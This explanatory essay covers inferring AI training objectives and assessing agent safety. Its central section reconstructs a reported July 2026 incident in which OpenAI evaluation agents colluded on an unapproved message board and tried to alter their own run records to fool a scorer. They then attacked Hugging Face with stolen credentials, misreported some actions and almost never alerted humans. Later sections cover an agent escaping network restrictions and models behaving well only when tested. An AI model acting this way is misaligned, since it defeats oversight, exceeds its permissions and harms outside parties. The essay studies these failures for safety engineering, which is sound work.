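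An auditor may correctly guess how a model behaves without learning what goal the behaviour serves. For example, an auditor who learns that a model flatters people can expect more flattery. But the model might flatter to win approval or to sell something, and these goals would lead to different behaviour once flattery stopped working.

### Reconstructing the objective from training

A developer has the versions of the model she saved during training and the rewards it earned, which most outsiders lack. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses both to turn an opaque reward into a short list of objectives in plain language. A language model compares successive versions' answers to the same prompts and proposes what has changed, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Other models score the answers on each proposal. The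 method keeps the proposal that best explains the reward, then repeats the process on whatever is still unexplained.

The result is an approximation of the reward $r$ as a combination of readable scores $r_i$, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)\approx\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

To test such a list, Chen and colleagues trained a fresh model on it and scored that model on the original reward. The fresh model consistently earned over 90% as much as the originally trained model. The significance of this result depends on how much the model earned before training. If an untrained model already earned 80%, reaching 90% would mean the list had captured only half of the improvement.

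The new models behaved less like the original than their rewards suggest. The researchers showed people an answer from the original trained model and asked which of four other models had given the most similar answer. People picked the model trained on the recovered objectives 35.6% of the time and the untrained model 20.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Even an identical model might not be picked every time, because two answers from the same model can differ. An engineer who wants a bound cares about what the agent does, and two models can earn similar rewards by behaving differently.

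Chen and colleagues trained a model on a reward meant to encourage helpfulness, then used the method to search for the objectives 34 times. In 58.8% of the searches, the resulting list included a misaligned objective, such as becoming more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A simpler approach, which asked a language model to list objectives after looking once at a sample of answers, never found a misaligned objective. But a developer who ran the better method only once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

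The list describes what training rewarded, which may differ from what the finished model pursues. The model could also have picked up a motive that the method could not detect because the motive had no effect on the reward.

### Inferring a reward from finished models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer the reward from outputs alone. They trained small and medium-sized language models to continue sentences without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, their method compares a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model with one from the original model, and assumes the trained model's continuation has the higher reward. An outsider who can query both models could obtain this information.

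Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, the method keeps a probability distribution over them instead of choosing one. It represents each continuation $o$ by a list of numbers $\phi(o)$ taken from the model's internal activations and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, $R(o)=\theta\cdot\phi(o)$. It starts with an uninformative prior over the weights $\theta$ and, over five rounds, narrows the range of plausible weights as it processes more pairs.

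Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, when many different rewards still fitted the data, the model learned to exploit it by repeating itself or breaking off in fragments to avoid toxic words. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the real classifier. An inferred reward can thus describe existing behaviour reasonably well and still be dangerous to optimise, which is a good reason to test it this way before relying on it.

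The method was less successful with helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer above the original's about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a model with eight billion parameters instead of one billion hardly changed this figure.

An engineer would especially like to know when not to trust an inferred reward. Bou and colleagues report that their method's uncertainty rises almost perfectly in line with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this follows from the formula. They centre the features on the training average and treat the uncertainties of the weights as independent, so the variance of the reward is

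$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty about weight $i$. A text twice as far from the average in every feature has four times the variance, whatever the model's real objective is. The warning is still useful, but it covers only disagreement among weighted sums of these particular features. If the real objective has another form, every reward under consideration could be wrong in the same way, and the method could be confident about a bad prediction.

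The retrained model behaved well on prompts that the method hadn't seen, so the recovered reward was useful beyond the examples it came from. But those prompts were still requests for a short continuation, and the reward depended only on the text. Neither Bou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether a recovered objective predicts what an agent does when its actions have new consequences, such as when it first gets a password that opens the grader's files.

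The developer with the broken dates could run a small test of this kind. Suppose an auditor concluded from her agent's past repairs that it pursues working code. She could write down what this implies the agent will do about the test that wrongly requires 31 April, then run the agent on a copy of the project and see whether it reports the test or makes it pass. If it made the test pass, she would know that the description was wrong or incomplete. If it reported the test, she would have one successful prediction, but would still need a reason to expect the same from an agent that had found a way to change its own score.

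## What OpenAI's agents pursued in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI spent days looking for ways to change their own scores. Three outside researchers later studied what the agents had written and reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Their report is better evidence than maze experiments of what such agents pursue when their task goes wrong, because agents in a maze have four possible moves, whereas these agents had days to work and could choose among very different ways of using them.

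OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each task names a program and one flaw in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve and submit a hidden piece of data called the flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that the named flaw doesn't make this possible in roughly 30–40% of the tasks, so many agents were mistakenly given an impossible task. Their instructions told them to use only the named flaw and said that any other approach would fail.

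OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

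The agents might have been trying to pass the scorer that OpenAI actually ran, to pass a stricter scorer that they thought they faced, or to become more capable as a group. These hypotheses make different predictions, and the record is detailed enough to check some of them.

### The scorer that OpenAI ran

As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only whether an agent had submitted the right flag. Let $F$ be 1 if the flag is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score was then simply

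$$R=F.$$

Within hours of the first messages on their main message board, the agents could work out the right flag for any task. One agent confirmed this by retrieving its own flag from the program and comparing it with the one it had worked out. Many of these agents kept working for days, whereas an agent that was maximising $R$ and knew how the scorer worked would have submitted its flag and finished.

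The agents also treated seeing the right answer, the flag, as a danger. They used "poisoned" for any agent that had already seen its flag, and some tried to stop newcomers from seeing theirs. Under OpenAI's scorer, seeing the flag could only help. The scorer therefore describes what the agents were doing very poorly, even though it was the only one of the three candidates that existed as code.

### The scorer the agents believed in

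The agents had read the published ExploitGym paper. They concluded from it that a model would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by other means. They "believed" this in the sense that they wrote it in their reasoning and acted accordingly. Let $C$ be 1 if the scorer accepts that the agent used the named flaw, and 0 otherwise. The score they expected was

$$\hat R=F\cdot C.$$

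A rough calculation shows why an agent with this belief would carry on. Suppose it has the right flag and thinks there is a probability $p$ that the strict check exists. Further work has a probability $s$ of finding a way past the check and a probability $c$ of ruining the run. The agent's chances of a pass are then

$$V_{\text{submit}}=1-p,\qquad V_{\text{continue}}=(1-c)(1-p+ps).$$

With $p=0.9$, $s=0.2$ and $c=0.05$, submitting at once gives a 10% chance and continuing gives about 27%. If the agent knew there was no strict check, $p$ would be 0, and continuing would lower its chance from 100% to 95%.

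The evidence fits $\hat R$ much better than $R$. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board was aimed at getting past the imagined check. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents showed no comparable interest in disguising their reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the scorer would not read.

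The agent that coordinated much of this work behaved similarly during the attack. It sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems had any connection to the programs they were supposed to exploit. When they found none, it appeared to stop pursuing those systems. Its transcript ends shortly afterwards, though, so it may have run out of budget instead.

An agent that wants a pass from the actual scorer and an agent that wants one from the imagined scorer may have the same goal but different beliefs. In LeCun's design, their cost modules would be identical, but the second agent's world model would contain a mistake. This makes the result less strange, but no easier to predict.

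The check the agents imagined also matched the assigned goal very closely, because it tested for exactly what the instructions demanded. An agent pursuing the assigned goal itself would have used the named flaw, or stopped when it found it couldn't. Many of these agents concluded that their task was impossible and then looked for a way to make it appear done.

### Risking a run for the others

Neither scorer explains why an agent would endanger its own run to help others. Some experiments could send information about the scoring to the board only after the agent running them had submitted its answer and stopped, so that agent would never see the result, and a mistake could ruin its run. Several agents volunteered for these experiments or for others that might disable them, and some of their runs ended early.

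One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to volunteer because it would give up its chance. Others urged it on, and it eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, asked for a two-hour delay, and came under pressure to keep its word. In its reasoning, it mentioned being reluctant to throw away its budget, then decided that fairness and the high value to many others mattered more. Wijk and colleagues are not certain that this agent went through with it.

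Both agents in these examples thought they were already poisoned, so even a very slight concern for the others could explain what looks like strong altruism. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment would certainly end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by ten percentage points each. By running the experiment, the agent would give up 0.01 expected passes and the others would gain 30. It will volunteer if it gives another agent's pass more than one three-thousandth of the weight it gives its own.

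Agents could be less generous when they thought they had more to lose. The agent that had first proposed the experiments on scoring planned an ambitious one for the end of its own run. It then estimated that its flag had a more than 90% chance of being accepted as it stood and that the experiment carried a risk of more than 10%. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting.

Still, the investigators saw very little free-riding. Agents usually shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and the agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget. Concern for the group explains this better than either scorer does. Obedience might also explain part of it, because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. One agent that expected to be sacrificed wrote that it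 should "obey collective".

At times, the agents also behaved differently from agents devoted only to the group's capability. One agent found email credentials and considered using them to send a dataset's owner a polite request for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agents gave up a possible source of information on ethical grounds, during an effort that violated much more serious limits.

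### The reasons agents gave for joining the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Once it had produced a first success on 11 July, over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

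| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to exploit | 25 |
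| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

Agents had three to four reasons on average. The model classified understanding the scorer as the main reason for around 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main reason for about 30. The investigators found these two motives hard to separate and did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

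The table supports the imagined scorer as the leading explanation of the attack. Concern for the group explains the risky experiments better than the attack, since only about a fifth of the agents mentioned it in connection with the attack. But 66 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. The agent that gained the deepest early access reasoned that records on the site might contain something new and that it had enough budget to help the others. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would earn them a pass.

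The agents generally recognised that they had gone outside their assignment. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept exploring with stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

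### What the true scoring code would have predicted

Suppose an engineer had read OpenAI's scoring code before the run and assumed that the agents would maximise the score it computed. She would have found a real weakness, since the code accepted a correct flag however an agent had obtained it. She would have predicted that some agents would exploit this, collect their passes and stop. She would have prepared for an inflated benchmark result but not for an attack on another company, because an agent with a guaranteed pass could not raise its score by attacking one.

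She would have correctly predicted that the agents would look for a way to cheat, but she would have been wrong about what they did next. Their decision to continue depended on $p$, the probability they assigned to a strict check, and $p$ does not appear in the scoring code. The agents got $p$ from a paper about the benchmark. They inferred the check from that paper, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include it.

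If she had also read the paper and known that many tasks were impossible, she could have come much closer. She might have predicted that the agents would try to learn how the scorer worked and would value any information about earlier runs. Even if she knew which openings would attract the agents, she could not have predicted which ones they would find, so she still could not have named Hugging Face as the target. It drew little interest on the board until one agent found a way into its systems, and then hundreds of agents switched to it within hours.

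In Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion from the agents' mistake. She thinks that if the agents had read that people check the runs for cheating, they would probably have begun a similarly ambitious effort to deal with human reviewers. Nobody has tested this, but it is a natural extrapolation from the imagined scorer, and it would mean that changing what agents read about their evaluation can redirect them even if the scoring code stays the same.

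### Habits from training and plans that went beyond them

In the interview, Cotra argues that the agents were pursuing something broader than passing a test. For example, they put considerable effort into getting better internet access, often because it might be generally useful to the collective. She describes this as an interest in more capability, knowledge and freedom of action. She says earlier cases of reward hacking usually involved a specific trick for a specific test.

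This behaviour is hard to interpret because the inequality about extra options predicts it for many different goals. An agent that wants a pass should value better access, and so should an agent that wants its group to be powerful. The two goals would lead to different behaviour once every agent had a pass and budget left. That situation did not arise, because the agents didn't know that they could already pass.

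OpenAI looked for the cause of the behaviour in its own training and published its findings in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released the same day as the independent investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviours. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

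Communication between agents seems to have a similar history. According to Cotra's summary of the technical report, OpenAI trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool, and unapproved message boards also appeared during training and may have been rewarded. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the report, notes that both probing and communication became more frequent as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident.

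One would expect this if reward strengthens whatever the network was doing when it succeeded. That would also explain why agents were so quick to use the board. But the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training, so no reward could have strengthened that plan as a whole. Cotra concludes that training had given them both particular habits and a general ability to plan. She compares them to people, who inherit certain drives but can also make a long-term plan to become a senator.

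The record supports Cotra on the ability to plan, but it provides less evidence about where the planning took place. A few coordinating agents broke large projects into assignments, and others passed on parts of them. Most agents needed only to respond sensibly to the latest messages. The group could therefore carry out a plan that few of its members had thought through, and tests of single agents might not reveal that ability.

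Cotra also gives a reason why the agents cared about an evaluation whose results would not change their weights. A model that made an effort only during training would be useless in practice, so its developers would discard it and train another. This explains why effort carries over from training to use, whether or not reward has become the agent's goal.

She compares the incident with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, to show how much had changed. The most ambitious cases in that report lasted hours. In one, an agent accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to break into METR's systems to restore it. The July agents worked on their projects for about five days, and she thinks some of those projects would have needed weeks.

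An engineer can't estimate a failure rate by counting the 700 participants. Most were copies of one model, with similar instructions, reading the same messages, so their decisions were closely linked and should be treated more like one incident than 700 independent failures. Almost none of the agents considered reporting the others, which suggests that the same link would defeat a safeguard that relied on them to do so.

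### Trying hard to complete the task

A simpler reading is that the agents had no aim beyond completing their tasks and went much too far in pursuing it. OpenAI takes roughly this view. According to Axios, the company says the actions stemmed from attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations. The agents cheated most often when their tasks were impossible, and they showed little interest in people. They rarely tried to deceive people directly, and when they did, it was mostly to accomplish their next step, such as when they gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description.

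Cotra mentions another case from OpenAI's account that fits this reading. An agent whose biology task required a missing or broken tool also broke out of its containment and cheated. Whether a task is impossible therefore seems to matter more than whether it involves security. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, suggested that a hacking task might make a model more likely to hack. She replied that the investigators had found no particular evidence for this, though they could not run the comparison that would settle it.

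The simpler reading is wrong if "the task" means the assigned goal, because the instructions ruled out other approaches and the agents often acknowledged that they were breaking the rules. If "the task" means getting a pass by any available means, the reading fits most of what the agents did. It still doesn't easily explain why an agent would end its own run early to benefit others, unless that agent had taken on the group's task as its own.

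This reading is also not very reassuring. If it is right, a large and strategic attack on an outside company required only hard tasks, a mistaken belief about the scoring and a strong habit of persistence, without any hostile aim or plan to escape human control.

### How far the record can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read these themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies but say they might have missed some. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had misreported, though all the cases the investigators found were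 small tests.

Their drafts show how much the conclusions depended on the data. The transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the scale of the group projects on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it trained the main model. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore cannot confirm what the company found about its own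 training.

The agents in the record are also a selected group. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents joined the board, usually because they were already looking for a way to cheat. The report doesn't describe what the others did when their tasks proved impossible. It may therefore be much better evidence of what agents do once they have found such a board than of how a typical agent behaves.

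Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, a model sometimes submitted a cheat that its reasoning had never mentioned. The agents' statements about fairness and sacrifice could also partly be phrases learned from stories about people. This doubt affects the case for the imagined scorer less, because that case is also based on what the agents did: they had the right flags, kept working and warned others not to look. The case that the agents were concerned with the group is based partly on runs that ended early, but more on how the agents described their choices.

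The final submissions would have been a useful check, since submitting a known flag at the last moment would have shown that an agent thought the scorer might be lenient. But a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the runs ended them, and the investigators did not closely examine what the others submitted. Researchers could also repeat the run with only solvable tasks, or with a benchmark paper that described a different scorer. But OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to research, so for now nobody can repeat the run with that model.

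## How developers and safety engineers assess agents without a known objective

Several times a year, OpenAI and its competitors have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Since they can't calculate the answer from an objective, they test the model, work out how it could cause an accident in a particular system, and write down why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

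### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the developer with the broken dates runs her agent on 3,000 repair tasks and finds nothing wrong with any of the results. If the agent fails each task independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.001, so she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For $n$ clean runs, the limit is roughly

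$$p\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is a proper bound, and it doesn't require knowing what the agent is pursuing, but it is loose. A rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses, and she would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to 1 in a million. The limit also depends on her recognising failures, and it doubles if her checks catch only half of them.

The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent samples of the agent's later work, which is doubtful for an agent that may recognise a test. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 300 of the 3,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit.

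Copies of an agent can also act together. If the 3,000 runs came from 30 groups of 100 agents, and the agents in each group read the same messages and all made the same choice, the developer has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%. This shared behavior can also cluster failures after release. An average of 1 in 1,000 might mean a bad run every day, or months of good work followed by hundreds of bad runs within hours, as on Hugging Face's systems.

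Testing also puts no limit on failures in kinds of tasks it never covered. Suppose 1% of the agent's real tasks are like this, such as its first job with the password to a customer database. The agent could fail all of them, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. These may also be the tasks where a failure does the most damage.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

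In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how close a model came to failing each test, which gives more information than the absence of failures alone. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying if someone sends the same request again, a chance they call the elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers study how the highest one grows as the number of requests increases.

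Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, they assume that

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k},$$

and they fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. The left side has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula takes off another third for each further factor of ten. It predicts a probability of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests and seen no failure would have good reason to expect one after release.

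For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any single request would elicit the instructions in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. This method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities.

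These forecasts are useful warnings, but a developer can't treat them as limits when between one in seven and one in four is wrong by more than a factor of ten. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not change their approach when it failed. The method is also hard to apply to agents. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular text, which can be calculated from the model in a single step. An agent's failure may take hundreds of commands, with replies from other machines in between. The developer would have to estimate its probability by repeating the whole run, and estimating a one-in-a-million chance would take millions of repetitions.

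Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict failures in long tasks from cheaper tests. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. This combination comes partly from criminology, where theories explain harmful conduct by motive, ability and weak control together. They compared the combined score with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, where an agent failed only if it carried out a harmful plan and a monitoring model missed it. Across the 13 models, the combined score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84.

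The motive score is an interesting substitute for an objective because it adds up tendencies such as self-preservation and flattery without assuming that a single function produces them. But Huang and colleagues built each scenario around the same tendencies that their tests measure, which made a positive correlation more likely than it would be for accidents outside the tests. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to the same Qwen family. For single models in single scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. A developer could reasonably use such a score to decide which of two models needs closer study, but not to estimate how often either will fail.

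### Whether any number of tests can settle what a model has learned

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, considers this whole line of work hopeless. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Any test results from before that moment would fit both rules. Since there are infinitely many rules of the second kind and testers can run only finitely many tests, Arvan concludes that testing can at best create an illusion of safety. He thinks studying a model's internals has the same weakness, because it too covers only a tiny share of the situations the model could face.

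His premise is correct, and it is consistent with the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that behaviour in training does not determine the reward for new outcomes. But the argument would apply just as well to a bridge. Every observation of the bridge is also consistent with the rule that it stands until next Tuesday and then collapses. No test has excluded this rule, but engineers dismiss it because of what they know about steel. A developer can likewise use what she knows about training. She has little reason to expect a model to change its behaviour on a particular date unless the training text or the rewards had something to do with that date.

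This reply works less well against a rule such as "behave while someone is watching". That rule is short, many people follow it, and training can reward it. Testers can still look for it by making the agent believe it has reached an unmonitored server. They can't convincingly simulate the agent having control over humanity, so Arvan is right that no test will settle how it would behave then. In other cases, he shows that test results need further assumptions to support a bound, as they do for aircraft engines.

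Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But deterrence works only on an agent that cares about the penalty. If, as Arvan argues, no finite set of observations can show what a model has learned, then observations can't show that it cares about penalties either.

### Looking for unsafe actions instead of goals

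Engineers can also start from the accident they want to prevent and work backwards. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain why older methods for this suit AI badly. Those methods work best when engineers can trace a failure to a broken part, and they were made for systems in which most behaviour is deterministic and people have explicitly programmed many of the objectives. An AI model may meet none of these conditions, and it can contribute to an accident even when it does exactly what it learned in training.

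Barrett and colleagues recommend Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, railways and car-making. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an AI agent, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. An accident happens when the commands fail to keep the process within its safety constraints.

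*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to send the company's code outside. The analysis assumes that nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The analyst first identifies the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram of who can command what, works out how each command could become unsafe, and finally looks for the circumstances that would lead to an unsafe command.

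The third step would look like this for the agent with the broken dates. Suppose the loss is that customers' bookings disappear, and the hazard is that the live program stores a date that doesn't exist. One command in the diagram is the agent's change to the date function. STPA lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Way the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | The agent reports success without changing anything, and the program keeps storing bad dates |
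| The agent gives it, and it causes the hazard | The new function accepts 31 April because a test requires it |
| The timing or order is wrong | The new function goes live before the developer has corrected the bad test |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent changes the function but stops before updating the code that calls it |

The developer can fill in this table without knowing why the agent would do any of these things. She can also restate the hazard as a constraint that the live program must never store a date that doesn't exist. A few lines of code in front of the database can enforce it, whatever the agent is pursuing.

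Some of the hazards and unsafe commands listed in Mylius's analysis, published in September 2025, have since occurred. One hazard is that an agent sets up unauthorised communication channels, which OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. One unsafe command is that a company's safety team shuts a system down too late after an attempted leak. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An engineer who had asked whether a shutdown could come too late would probably have wanted the alarm to stop the run automatically.

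The method can take fairly little labor. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

An STPA table contains no probabilities, however, and nobody can prove that it is complete. The table depends on the diagram. An analyst who left out a shared cache wouldn't ask what agents might write there, and an agent looking for a way around its limits may find a connection that nobody drew. Barrett and colleagues consider only a simple control system and have not fully dealt with systems of several AI agents, which is the case that mattered in July. They also set alignment aside and consider it an open question whether their framework would work for a system with human-level general intelligence.

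### How a safety case fits together

Developers need a way to combine test results, hazard tables and sandboxes into a decision. Many industries use a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system would be safe enough. The argument starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each.

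The developer's main claim might be that her agent is safe enough to repair dates in the company's program. She could argue that it can't do serious harm, because the sandbox lets it change only one file and nobody has managed to break out. She could argue that a colleague, who reads every change before it goes live, would catch a harmful one. Or she could argue that the agent wouldn't try to do harm, because of how its makers trained it and how it behaved in tests. Only this last argument requires a view about what the agent pursues.

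Safety arguments that don't depend on knowing an agent's goals get weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into three tiers by how easily people could lose control of them, though OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. A model in the second tier can reliably evade many kinds of detection. In the third tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control, so a developer couldn't argue that monitoring would catch it. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and instructions may bring out more, so those tests alone can't show that a model is unable to do harm.

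In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the AI industry's safety cases with an older practice that began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and find the new ones inadequate. Engineers traditionally begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they scrap the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that this means calling a model safe because its makers couldn't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the case.

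They also criticise a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. For an agent, that argument would have to explain why 3,000 clean runs are good evidence about the next million, and so why we should believe the agent hadn't recognised the tests. Without it, a safety case can become what engineers call paper safety, a document that approves a decision already made.

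The comparison with aircraft is limited because a developer can't calculate how removing a flawed test from the training data will change the finished agent, whereas an engineer can calculate how much more stress a thicker turbine blade will bear. Golechha and colleagues found that two training runs with the same reward function produced agents that misbehaved at quite different rates. A record of careful decisions is still worth having, but it supports less confidence when nobody can predict what each decision does.

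### Anthropic's argument that its models would not try

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes a long argument that does depend on what the model pursues. It rests on three claims. The first is that there was little prior reason to expect a dangerous model, given the company's experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model even on purpose. The second is that an assessment before release found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The third is that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues along the same lines.

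A clean result is only as trustworthy as the claim that the model couldn't undermine the assessment, because a model that recognised the tests and hid its aims would also get a clean result. That claim rests partly on the model's unreliability on complex tasks, so it weakens with each improvement in the model.

Even if Anthropic is right that the model has no coherent misaligned goal, the attack on Hugging Face may not have needed one. The finding of limited misalignment in particular contexts could therefore be more important, depending on how often those contexts come up in use.

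According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the company assessed the model's alignment risk partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This method saves a great deal of work, and it can be more reliable than an absolute estimate when both models take the same tests. But it carries over any mistake in the earlier rating, and it can miss small changes that add up. If the tests can't detect increases of less than 20% in some kind of misconduct, five models in a row could each pass a comparison with the one before while the misconduct became nearly two and a half times as common.

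### Safety cases for training runs

The July attack happened before any release, so a safety case for releasing the model would not have covered it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

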